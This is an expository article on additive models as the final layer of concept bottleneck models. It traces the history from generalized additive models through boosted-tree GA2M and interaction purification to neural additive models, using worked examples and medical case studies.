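# Additive models with one curve per concept: from neural additive models to concept bottlenecks

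## Concept scores and the layer that combines them

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on named properties, or concepts, such as "striped wings" in a photograph of a bird, and then computes its answer from those scores only. The second step is usually a weighted sum, with one fixed weight per concept. An additive model replaces each weight with a learned curve, so a concept can matter a lot over one part of its range and hardly at all over another, and a reader can still plot its whole effect on one graph. Statisticians have fitted such curves to tables of data since 1986, and researchers began fitting them to concept scores around 2022.

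### The bottleneck

A concept score is a number that a model assigns to an input for one human-readable property. An encoder g, usually a large neural network, turns an input x into K concept scores, c1 to cK. A head f turns the scores into the final prediction, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). The scores are called a "bottleneck" because the input can affect the prediction only through them.

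In 2009, systems for recognising faces and animals already used human-chosen attributes as an intermediate step. Networks trained directly from pixels to answers later overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tried it on two tasks. In the first, the model grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis from an X-ray, on a scale from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts are clinical signs that radiologists had also graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, the model picks the species of a photographed bird out of 200, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

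The head was a single linear layer for the bird task and a small three-layer neural network for the knee task, a difference that later accounts often omit. The neural network can transform and combine the scores in almost any way.

### Training the two parts, and correcting a score

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. Independent training fits the encoder to predict the annotated concepts and separately fits the head to predict the answer from the annotations, so the head receives predicted scores only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder first, freezes it, and then fits the head to the encoder's predicted scores. Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where the designer chooses λ.

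On the birds, the independent and sequential models named the wrong species for about 24% of the test photographs, the joint model for 19.9%, and an ordinary network with no concept training for 17.5%. On the knees, all three versions had a slightly lower average error than the ordinary network. Joint training gave the best of the three results on the birds, but Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, note that jointly trained scores can drift from their intended meanings. This problem is known as leakage, in which a score carries information about the answer beyond the concept it is named for.

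The training method also determines which concept scores the curves are fitted to. If the annotations are yes-or-no, independent training fits the head only to zeros and ones. The data then don't determine a curve's value at 0.5, even though the encoder will later produce scores of 0.5. Sequential and joint training supply intermediate scores.

In a test-time intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept score with the true value, and the head recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the radiologists' grades for the predicted scores. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. For the birds, the heads of the sequential and joint models took raw scores on an unbounded scale, with no obvious values for "present" and "absent". Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of each concept's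 training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

An intervention changes a concept score in the model, and its effect on the prediction does not show what would happen if someone made the same change in the patient. For example, swelling may predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not change the arthritis.

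### The usual head is linear

A linear head gives each concept k a weight wk and computes b + w1·c1 + ... + wK·cK, where b is a constant. If there are several possible answers, each gets its own constant and weights, so the bird model needs 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights.

Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, writes that most interpretability work uses a simple linear model to get from concepts to answer, and names neural additive models, whose curves are small neural networks, among a few exceptions. Barbiero also classifies the original concept bottleneck models as linear, which is correct for the bird models but not for the knee models. In the survey *What's in the Bottle?* by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), a table of 108 works lists a linear head for 71 of them, counting one that also uses a small neural network. The survey has no category for additive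 heads.

Recent models still combine concept scores linearly. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) focus on making each score depend on the right region of the image, then combine the scores with a dense linear layer. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) models how concepts occur together and also uses a head that is linear in the concepts.

The attraction is easy to see. A weight is one number, and it holds everywhere: raising a score by 0.1 moves the sum by the same amount whatever the starting point and whatever the other scores are. That is also the limitation. Three common patterns are out of reach:

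- a threshold, where a score has no effect until it passes some level;
- saturation, where the first increases matter and later ones hardly do;
- an effect that rises and then falls.

The first two shapes appear in ordinary data. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, fitted curves to raw features in medical records. Among heart-transplant patients, the relative risk of death stayed about level up to age 45 and then rose sharply. In a study of survival after breast cancer surgery, the effect of the number of affected lymph nodes closely followed a logarithm, so each additional node had a smaller effect than the one before. A straight line would misrepresent both relationships. Neither result involves concept scores, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the second step of a concept bottleneck can be treated as a problem on tabular data, with concept scores as the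 columns. We can therefore expect methods built for tables to carry over, but the same shapes may not appear.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer knee head with a linear one, accuracy before any correction was about the same, but correcting the concept scores helped less. The researchers could not explain why. A three-layer network can make the effect of a single score nonlinear and can also make it depend on the other scores. A linear head can do neither, so the experiment does not show which limitation made the corrections less helpful.

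A linear head causes another problem when the encoder's last step is also linear, as in many recent models that compute concept scores from the output of a pretrained vision-language network. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single weighted sum. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) concludes that such a model degenerates into a plain linear classifier that bypasses the bottleneck, and proposes a nonlinear encoder instead. Curves in the head would also prevent this, because a sum of nonlinear functions of weighted sums is no longer a weighted sum.

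### One curve per concept

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each product wk·ck with a function of ck alone:

link(E[y]) = b + f1(c1) + f2(c2) + ... + fK(cK)

E[y] is the expected value of the answer given the scores, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes". Each fk is a shape function, a learned one-dimensional curve that turns a concept's score into its contribution to the prediction. Concept k contributes fk(ck), the height of its curve at the score ck. A linear head is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A task with many possible answers needs a separate set of curves for each answer, so the bird model's 22,400 weights would become 22,400 curves.

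The link function is the fixed function that connects the additive sum to the predicted mean or probability. When the answer is a quantity, such as an arthritis grade, the link can do nothing at all. When the answer is a probability p, the usual choice is the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Hastie and Tibshirani give a practical reason for it. A sum of curves can come out at any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and the logit reconciles the two. To get from the sum s back to a probability, one applies the inverse of the logit, the logistic function: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, give "logistic" as an example of a link, which strictly speaking is the inverse.)

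The logistic function is S-shaped, so a linear head's probabilities level off, but only when the total is extreme. A linear head cannot let one concept's effect level off while the others still matter, or make the same concept count for the answer at one score and against it at another.

Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged, so the height of a single curve means nothing. Agarwal and colleagues fix this by centring the curves. They subtract from each curve its average over the training data and adjust the constant b to compensate. A contribution of zero then means that the concept's effect equals its average, and a positive contribution raises the probability from the baseline set by b. Centring does not determine how to divide an effect among concepts that tend to occur together.

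If a concept score is always 0 or 1, a curve can do no more than a straight line, because a line can match any curve at two points. Park's head takes binary concepts, so giving it one curve per concept would change nothing. Curves can only make a difference when scores are graded, such as probabilities, similarities, or a radiologist's ratings from 0 to 3.

### One prediction, worked twice

Suppose a model uses three scores between 0 and 1 to decide whether a photograph shows a particular species of bird. The scores measure how striped the wings are, how much of the breast is red, and how long the bill is. The photograph scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the averages over the training data are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. All the numbers in this example are invented.

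A linear head with weights 2, 3 and 1 and a constant of −3 combines concept scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 into the sum −3 + 1.8 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 1.6, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.83. Centring the scores doesn't change this probability. Each contribution becomes the weight times the score's distance from its average, and the constant rises from −3 to −0.5 to compensate.

Suppose the species has a small red patch on its breast, and a bird with an entirely red breast belongs to a different species. A head with curves can represent this. Its curve for red rises to +1.2 at a score of 0.4 and falls to −1.4 at 0.8. The curve for striping levels off at +0.7 once the score reaches 0.6. The curve for the bill is a step, equal to −0.3 below a score of 0.5 and higher above that score. For simplicity, the centred constant is again −0.5.

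| | Score | Contribution, linear head | Contribution, curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Striped wings | 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Red breast | 0.8 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| Long bill | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Sum | | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| Probability | | 0.83 | 0.18 |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from one row. With a fixed positive weight, more red is always more evidence for the species. No weight can make a little red evidence for the species and a lot of red evidence against it.

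### What no sum of curves can express

A linear head restricts each concept's contribution to a straight line, and it does not allow interactions, in which the effect of one concept depends on the value of another. Replacing the lines with curves removes only the first restriction. *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) defines a function F as having an interaction between two of its variables if the change in F from changing one of them depends on the value of the other.

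This gives a test that needs only four evaluations. Choose two values for the first concept, a and a′, and two for the second, b and b′, hold everything else fixed, and compute the second difference:

F(a′, b′) − F(a′, b) − F(a, b′) + F(a, b)

If F is a sum of curves, the second difference is always zero, because each curve's value at each point is added once and subtracted once. So if the second difference is nonzero for even one choice of values, no set of single-concept curves can reproduce F, however flexible the curves are. For example, a rule that gives 1 when a bird has both striped wings and a red breast, and 0 otherwise, has a second difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For smooth functions of numeric variables, Friedman and Popescu express the same condition as a mixed second derivative whose square, averaged over the data, is greater than zero.

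The result of the test depends on the scale. Suppose two concepts each add 2 to a sum that starts at −4. The four sums are −4, −2, −2 and 0, and their second difference is zero. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and their second difference is about 0.28. The same model therefore has an interaction on the probability scale but none on the logit scale. For a GAM, the relevant scale is the one on which the curves are added, before the inverse link turns the sum into a probability.

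## Splines, boosted trees and pairwise terms, 1986 to 2020

### Fitting one curve at a time

A least-squares routine finds all the weights of a linear head in one calculation. Curves take more work, because the right shape for one input depends on what the other curves already account for. Hastie and Tibshirani handled this with backfitting, an algorithm that Friedman and Stuetzle had published in 1981. It fits each curve in turn to whatever the others leave unexplained. For a numeric answer, the steps are:

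1. Set the constant b to the average answer, and set every curve to zero.
2. Take the first input. From each answer, subtract the constant and the current values of all the other curves. Plot what remains against the first input, fit a smooth curve through the points, and let it replace the old curve.
3. Subtract the new curve's average, so that it is centred on zero.
4. Do the same for every other input, then return to the first. Stop when the squared error no longer falls.

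The method's great advantage is that it needs a smoother for only one input at a time. A smoother averages over nearby data points, and with many inputs at once, hardly any points are near each other. The 1986 smoother estimated the curve's height at a given value by fitting a straight line to the data points in a window around that value and taking the line's height there. If the window covers all the data, every fit is the same straight line, and backfitting produces an ordinary linear regression.

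Yes-or-no answers need an outer loop. Given the current sum s and probability p for each case, the algorithm computes a working answer, s + (y − p) / (p(1 − p)), where y is 1 or 0. It backfits curves to these working answers, weighting each case by p(1 − p), then updates s and p and repeats. Hastie and Tibshirani used this on the breast cancer records of 306 patients, with three raw features. They measured misfit by the deviance, where lower is better. A constant alone gave 353.7, straight lines 328.8 and curves 308.2. Moving from lines to curves therefore reduced the deviance almost as much as moving from a constant to lines, though these figures come from the same patients used to fit the curves.

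Later accounts often describe the first generalized additive models as spline models, as Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, do. In 1986 splines were only one of the smoothers that could have gone into step 2. The cubic spline became the smoother a year later, in Hastie and Tibshirani (1987), *Generalized Additive Models, Cubic Splines and Penalized Likelihood*. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials joined so that the curve has no visible kinks. A smoothing spline is the curve f that minimises

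(squared error) + λ ∫ f″(c)² dc

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends at c, so the integral is a penalty on wiggliness, and λ sets its weight. A very large λ forces the curve into a straight line, and a small one lets it follow the data closely.

### Trees in place of splines

The penalty on bending heavily penalizes sudden jumps, so a smoothing spline turns a jump into a ramp. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) point out that many real effects do jump. For example, water freezes at a definite temperature, and people who grant loans or order medical procedures often apply a cut-off. Lou and colleagues compared splines with decision trees as shape functions on twelve datasets of raw features, one of them artificial.

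A decision tree for a single input divides the input's range into intervals and predicts a constant in each, so its graph is a staircase. One small tree is crude, but a sum of many can follow almost any shape, including jumps in the data. The researchers built these sums by gradient boosting. All curves start at zero. In each round, the algorithm visits every input, computes the whole model's current errors, fits a small tree to them using that input alone, and adds the tree to that input's curve. Backfitting would replace the curve instead of adding to it. The most accurate version used trees with two to four intervals and bagging, which here meant averaging 100 trees at each step, each fitted to a different random resample of the data.

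The table gives average error on the real datasets, scaled so that the error of spline curves is 1.00. For comparison, it includes a random forest, which averages many large trees that use all the inputs together and so isn't restricted to single-input effects.

| | Numeric answers | Yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| Spline curves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boosted, bagged trees | 0.95 | 0.94 |
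| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The results behind these averages varied widely. Among the five numeric tasks, straight lines had 3.5 times the error of splines on a dataset about computer activity and 1.8 times on the strength of concrete. On the other three tasks, the difference was 4% or less. Curves help when the true effects are nonlinear, and in these data they often weren't. The trees' advantage over splines also varied. They cut the error rate on spam detection from 6.4% to 4.8% but did slightly worse than splines on a music dataset.

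To find out why trees were usually more accurate than splines, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke refitted the models to ten random samples of each numeric dataset. The spline curves barely changed between samples, but on some datasets they were wrong in the same places each time. Small trees had less of this systematic error and were still reasonably stable. Large trees were unstable, and boosted trees with 16 intervals and no bagging had on average 36% more error than splines.

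The two kinds of curve also differ at the ends of an input's range. In the spam data, the spline curves for several word frequencies rose or fell steeply at the right-hand end, where there were few e-mails. The tree curves were less extreme there, as a tree's prediction is constant beyond its last cut. This could matter for concept scores, since a test-time intervention on the bird models sets a score close to the end of its range. If a head's curve is too steep there, the correction would change the prediction too much.

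Random forests remained well ahead on some tasks. When deciding whether a letter came from the first or second half of the alphabet, the best additive model was wrong 17.2% of the time and the random forest 6.2%. This gap came from interactions between features, so more flexible curves could not close it.

### Adding chosen pairs

A year later the same three researchers, joined by the statistician Giles Hooker, added terms for pairs of inputs. The result is GA2M, which Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, define as

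link(E[y]) = b + Σ fi(ci) + Σ fij(ci, cj)

where the second sum runs over selected pairs only. A function of two inputs can still be drawn. One input goes along each axis of a heatmap, and the colour at each point gives the contribution.

The difficulty is choosing among the pairs, since K inputs form K(K − 1)/2 of them, or 6,216 for the 112 bird attributes. Ideally one would fit a full two-input function for every pair, add the best one, refit the whole model and repeat, but this takes far too long. Lou and colleagues instead first fit the curves by boosting, as before, and then hold them fixed while they look for pairs that explain the residuals, the errors left by the curves.

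A procedure called FAST ranks the pairs. For each pair, it makes one cut on each input, which divides the plane into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cut positions and keeps the one with the lowest squared error. The pairs for which this crude predictor removes the most error rank highest. FAST is quick because it tabulates running totals once per pair, then uses them to compute the sum of the residuals and the number of cases in any quadrant without rereading the data.

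The earlier rule gives 1 only when a bird has both striped wings and a red breast. If each concept is present in half the photographs, independently of the other, the best pair of curves leaves a residual of +1/4 when the bird has both concepts or neither, and −1/4 when it has exactly one. Cutting on either concept alone gives an average residual of zero on both sides of the cut. Cutting on both together gives four quadrants with average residuals of +1/4 or −1/4, which account for all of the remaining error.

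Once FAST has ranked the pairs, the top ones go into the model and boosting fits a detailed heatmap for each. Every step of this second boosting run cuts one input once and then cuts the other input separately on each side of that cut. Adding up many such steps produces a finely divided grid. (Other researchers have since used small neural networks for the pair terms.)

On ten datasets of raw features, GA2M had on average 16% less error than curves alone on numeric tasks and 19% less on yes-or-no tasks. Random forests had 17% and 21% less, so adding pairs gave most of the improvement that random forests did. On the alphabet task, GA2M reduced the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6%, compared with 6.2% for the random forest. GA2M halved the error on both that task and a telecommunications dataset called Pole, which accounts for much of the average reduction. On the other eight, the reduction ranged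 from 2% to 26%.

These accurate models could be hard to read, because Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 pairs per model, which is more heatmaps than anyone will study. On Pole, adding pairs at random reduced the error from 21.6 to 11.4, while adding the pairs FAST chose reduced it to 10.6. Pole has 49 attributes and therefore fewer than 1,200 pairs, so a random thousand includes most of the useful ones. The result is evidence that adding pairs reduces error, but only weak evidence that FAST finds the few pairs that matter most.

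Better evidence on that point comes from artificial data, where the true pairs are known. In a test with ten inputs and 10,000 cases, FAST put ten of the eleven true pairs at the top of its list and ranked a false pair above the eleventh. It took about ten seconds, while the most thorough rival method took almost a week. With 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, FAST needed about a million cases to rank the pairs well, and it did poorly when there were fewer cases than pairs. The bird data also have fewer cases than pairs, with 5,994 training photographs, by the count in Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, and 6,216 pairs of attributes. The artificial functions may have been harder than bird identification, but a ranking of all the attribute pairs from so few photographs is suspect.

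Correlated inputs also cause false discoveries. If input 1 interacts with input 2, and input 6 is highly correlated with input 1, then inputs 6 and 2 will appear to interact. Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95, and FAST selected the false pair. The false pair's weight shrank quickly as boosting continued, because the true pair explained the same residuals. This correction depends on the true pair also being selected.

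### The explainable boosting machine

Most people who fit a GA2M today probably use the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, in the open-source library InterpretML. The library's documentation page, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes it as a fast implementation of GA2M. Boosting trains on one input at a time, cycling through the inputs with a learning rate so low that their order makes no difference. Each finished curve is a lookup table, so the program makes a prediction by looking up one number per term, adding them and applying the inverse link. For regression, the documented defaults are a learning rate of 0.04, trees with two leaves and 16 bagged copies of the model. Versions after 0.5.0 also mix in "greedy" steps, which favour the inputs that currently reduce the error most, unless the user turns them off.

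According to InterpretML's project page, the EBM can fit 100 million cases in several hours. AutoGluon, a library that automatically trains and compares many types of model, now includes the EBM.

When a task has more than two possible answers, each answer k has its own sum Fk of curves, and its probability is e^Fk divided by the sum of these exponentials over all answers. Adding the same function of an input to every answer's sum therefore changes no probability. A species of bird can become less likely as a concept score goes up even if its own curve rises, because the curves for other species may rise faster.

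A model of 200 species with all 6,216 attribute pairs would have more than 1.2 million heatmaps, one for each pair and species. InterpretML's project page states that EBMs include pairs by default, but the method page gives no separate rule for tasks with many classes. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, a log of the library's versions, lists support for multi-class purification from version 0.6.2 of June 2024, so the library can put multi-class pair terms into a standard form, explained below. Anyone fitting a head for many classes should still check whether the finished model contains pairs, and request them explicitly if it does not.

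### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known demonstration of GA2M used medical records. In the 1990s, a project on the cost of health care tried using machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate method that produced readable rules, trained on the same kind of data, had learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

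The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that used the pattern to decide who needed admission would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They could have repaired that error but could not find others like it, so they chose logistic regression, which is additive and linear.

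In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of these datasets with GA2M. The dataset has 46 raw features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. The team trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. They ran the same comparison on a second task, using 3,956 features to predict which of about 100,000 discharged patients would be back in hospital within 30 days.

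| | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On these tasks the readable models lost essentially no predictive performance, and adding pairwise terms to the curves raised the score by less than 0.004. The pneumonia model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. One of its heatmaps shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest in the youngest.

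The logistic regression model in the comparison also used step-shaped curves. Medical experts had divided each continuous feature into bands, such as ages 40 to 54, and the model gave each band its own weight. When Caruana and colleagues gave GA2M the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Much of the gain from boosting therefore seems to come from using the data to decide where the steps go.

GA2M learned the asthma pattern again, as a term that lowers the risk score of anyone with asthma. A doctor can see this term and set it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because every term is centred, deleting one doesn't shift the average risk score. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. They suspected the same cause, early and aggressive treatment.

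But asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so a single weight would show the same thing, and the logistic regression of the 1990s did give it a negative weight. The case is a strong argument for models whose terms a person can inspect one by one, but not for using curves instead of straight lines.

Other features in the study support that argument better. The curve for heart rate was unusually flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led the team to discover that the data contained no recorded rates in that range. Someone had treated all such rates as normal and entered them as zero, along with the rates that were never measured. The curve for age was low and flat up to 50, climbed steeply from about 66 and had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues thought the first jump might reflect retirement, with its changes in activity and insurance, but could not say whether the second was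 real. In the readmission data, a single weight would have hidden a reversal in the effect of outpatient visits. A few recent visits raised the risk, while 100 to 200 in a year lowered it, since many patients with that many visits come in regularly for dialysis.

The readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many to read through, so Caruana and colleagues sorted them by their contribution to a single patient's score and looked at the top few. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the four largest were all counts of earlier hospital stays. The same sorting would work for a head with a hundred or more concepts, but it explains only one prediction at a time and can miss a faulty curve that contributes little to that prediction.

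### How a pair and two curves trade effects

Centring fixes the height of each curve, which is enough to remove the ambiguity when a model contains only curves. If the model also has pair terms, the curve f1 can have any shape, because adding any function h(c1) of the first concept to f1 and subtracting it from the heatmap f12 leaves every prediction the same.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that the same function can be split between curves and heatmaps in very different ways. The function c1 + c2 + c1·c2 can be read as two rising lines and an interaction. It also equals (c1 + 1)(c2 + 1) − 1, which can be read as one heatmap and a constant, with no single-concept effects. A reader given the second version would conclude that neither concept matters on its own. Lou and colleagues ranked the importance of a GA2M's terms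 by the standard deviation of their contributions, and moving an effect from a curve to a heatmap changes that ranking without changing the model's behaviour.

Functional ANOVA removes the ambiguity by putting as much of the function as possible into the simplest terms. It writes the function as a constant, plus single-input effects, plus pairwise effects and so on. Each curve must average to zero, and so must each row and column of a heatmap when every cell is weighted by how common that combination of values is. If a row had a nonzero average, that average would be an effect of one input alone and would belong in that input's curve. As long as no input determines another, exactly one decomposition meets these constraints, and its interactions have the smallest possible variance.

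Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm moves averages out of the heatmaps and into the curves. It treats each heatmap as a grid of numbers and subtracts each row's weighted average from that row. It then adds the average to the curve for the row's input, at the value the row stands for. It does the same with the columns, and when all the heatmaps are done, it moves the curves' averages into the constant. One pass over the rows and columns is enough if the weights are equal, but otherwise correcting the columns can change the row averages, so the algorithm repeats until every average is close to zero. Nearly all of the movement happens in the first pass.

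The product c1·c2 of two yes-or-no concepts illustrates each step. Suppose each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The model starts with the whole effect in the heatmap and both curves flat at zero.

| c1 | c2 | Heatmap at the start | After correcting rows | After correcting columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
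| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/2 | +1/4 |

The row for c1 = 0 already averages zero. The row for c1 = 1 averages 1/2, which moves into the first curve. The columns then average −1/4 and +1/4, which move into the second curve. Centring the first curve shifts 1/4 into the constant, and the result is

c1·c2 = 1/4 + (c1 − 1/2)/2 + (c2 − 1/2)/2 + (c1 − 1/2)(c2 − 1/2)

Each of the last three terms is either +1/4 or −1/4, so each has a variance of 1/16. They are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 3/16, the variance of c1·c2 itself. The two single-concept effects account for two thirds of this and the interaction for one third. A model with no pair term can therefore account for most of the variance in "striped wings and a red breast", even though it sounds like a pure interaction.

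This misled Wright, Ziegler and König (2016), who tested whether random forests can detect interactions between genetic variants. One of their simulated rules contained only a product of two variants. Lengerich and colleagues point out that this rule, which was meant to be a pure interaction, has sizeable single-variant effects after purification, and that most of the rules differ in those effects while their interactions are equally strong. They also show that "and" and "or" contain the same interaction. With fair, independent concepts, "c1 or c2" has the same two curves as the product, but its constant is 3/4 and the signs in its heatmap are reversed.

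The split in variance depends on how common the concepts are. If each is present with probability p, still independently, the same algebra shows that the interaction accounts for (1 − p)/(1 + p) of the variance. That is one third at p = 1/2, but 82% at p = 0.1. The rule is the same in both cases, since the second difference of c1·c2 is still 1. But when both concepts are rare, a curve for either one alone poorly predicts whether the two occur together. This is discouraging for concept bottlenecks, because many useful concepts are rare.

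### Purified curves on real data

On data with raw features, purification sometimes changes the heatmaps greatly. Lengerich and colleagues fitted boosted trees with pairwise terms to California house prices. Before purification, the heatmap for latitude and longitude showed the highest prices in the Pacific Ocean. Afterwards, it no longer showed high prices there, and it showed the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

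GA2M should need less correction than ordinary boosted trees, since it fits its curves first and then fits the pairwise terms only to what the curves leave unexplained. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purifying a GA2M did not visibly change the curve for age, but it did change the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure that appeared in many pairs. Fitting in two stages therefore reduces the amount of single-input effects that end up in the heatmaps, but does not eliminate it. Some purified curves were also more jagged than before. Purification never changes a prediction, so the jaggedness was already in the model, as part of the heatmaps.

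The user still has to choose the weights for the averages. Lengerich and colleagues tried equal weights for all combinations of values, weights taken from the training data, and a mixture of the two. In a model built to imitate COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail decisions, this choice considerably changed the strength of the single-input effects. Equal weights count very rare combinations, such as a hummingbird's bill with webbed feet, as much as common ones. Weights from the data avoid that but tie the curves to one sample. In principle the weights should come from the true distribution, but it is seldom known. With a concept bottleneck, the user must also decide whether to count combinations of the annotated concepts or of the scores that the encoder produces, which can give different curves for the same head.

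Purification determines how an effect is split between a heatmap and its two curves, but not how it is split between two curves whose inputs rise and fall together. This second problem is called concurvity, and Zhang, Martinelli and John warn that averaging constraints do not solve it.

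## Neural additive models: one small network per input, from 2020

A boosted-tree GAM can serve as the head of a concept bottleneck once the encoder has finished training, but the two are hard to train together. Joint training adjusts the encoder according to how a small change in each concept score would change the error. The curves from boosted trees are staircases, flat everywhere except at their jumps, so a small change in a score usually leaves the error unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the trees with small neural networks in a paper released in 2020 and published in 2021. Their neural additive model, or NAM, is still a constant plus one curve per input, but gradient descent can train every curve.

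### One network per input

In a NAM, each shape function is a neural network with one input and one output. Each training step computes predictions for a batch of 1,024 cases, calculates how every weight in every network affects the error, and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. The networks therefore adjust to one another at every step, without a backfitting loop.

William Potts proposed an early version of this idea in 1999, called "generalized additive neural networks", typically with one to five hidden units per input. The networks stayed tiny because a person had to look at plots of the errors and decide whether to add or remove units. Agarwal and colleagues used larger networks, with either three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units or one layer of 1,024 units of a new kind that they designed for curves with jumps.

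### Curves with jumps

The usual hidden unit is a ReLU, which multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input, a network of ReLUs produces a curve made of straight segments. To approximate a jump, the curve needs a very steep segment. For example, rising by 1 over a distance of 0.01 takes a slope of 100. The network can represent such a slope, but training tends to produce smoother curves.

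Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial dataset. They took 100 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, assigned each a random probability, and used it to generate 100 yes-or-no labels per point, so the correct curve jumps at random. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network of 1,024 ReLUs still produced a fairly smooth curve, and so did one with three hidden layers. The test measures only whether a network can fit a jagged curve, not whether it generalises. The failure disappeared when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a batch, so the obstacle lies in the training procedure.

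Their remedy is the exp-centred unit, or ExU, which computes

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

where w and b are learned and f is an activation function. The exponential makes steep slopes easy to reach. An ordinary weight has to change by about 35 to take the slope from 20 to 55, while in an ExU w only has to go from 3 to 4. Training starts with w around 3 or 4, so the network begins with a jagged random curve, and the researchers found this crucial for fitting jumps.

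The activation is a capped ReLU, with the cap set to 1 in the experiments. The unit's output is then 0 below b, rises to 1 over a distance of e^(−w), and stays at 1. At w = 4 that distance is about 0.02, so each unit acts much like a single cut in a decision tree, and training can move the cut without changing the curve elsewhere.

Some jumps in real data matter. MIMIC-II is a dataset of intensive-care patients, and one of its raw features measures how well a patient's lungs oxygenate the blood. In the NAM's curve for this feature, the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. That is the average value, which someone had filled in for patients without a measurement, who were mostly healthier. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, found the same drop with boosted trees, whereas a spline turned it into a broad dip between 300 and 600.

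ExUs affected accuracy less than they affected the look of the curves. Agarwal and colleagues tuned the model separately for five datasets and selected ExUs for two of them. On MIMIC-II, ordinary ReLUs did about as well. On credit card fraud, ExUs reached an AUC of 0.980 and ReLUs about 0.974. Chang and colleagues found that this advantage depends on averaging many models. A single ExU model scored 0.975 on the fraud data and a single ReLU model 0.973.

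### Regularizers, ensembles and plots

A network that can follow any jagged curve can also follow noise. Agarwal and colleagues use four regularizers against this:

- Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step. The thinned-out ExU networks draw very jagged curves, but the full network draws something like their average, which is smooth apart from the large jumps.
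- Weight decay penalizes large weights.
- The output penalty is the average of the squared contributions, which keeps a curve near zero unless the data give a reason to move it.
- Feature dropout switches off whole networks at random. If two inputs are correlated, the model can't rely on one of them alone, so it spreads the credit over both.

The quantity that training minimises is

average over cases of [error + λ1 · (1/K) Σ fk(ck)²] + λ2 · (weight penalty)

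with the two kinds of dropout applied on top. In the tuned models, feature dropout was zero on four of the five datasets and 0.05 on the fifth. The tuning only considered accuracy, however, and feature dropout is mainly meant to influence which of several correlated inputs gets the credit. Someone who cares about the curves might want to use it even where it does nothing for accuracy.

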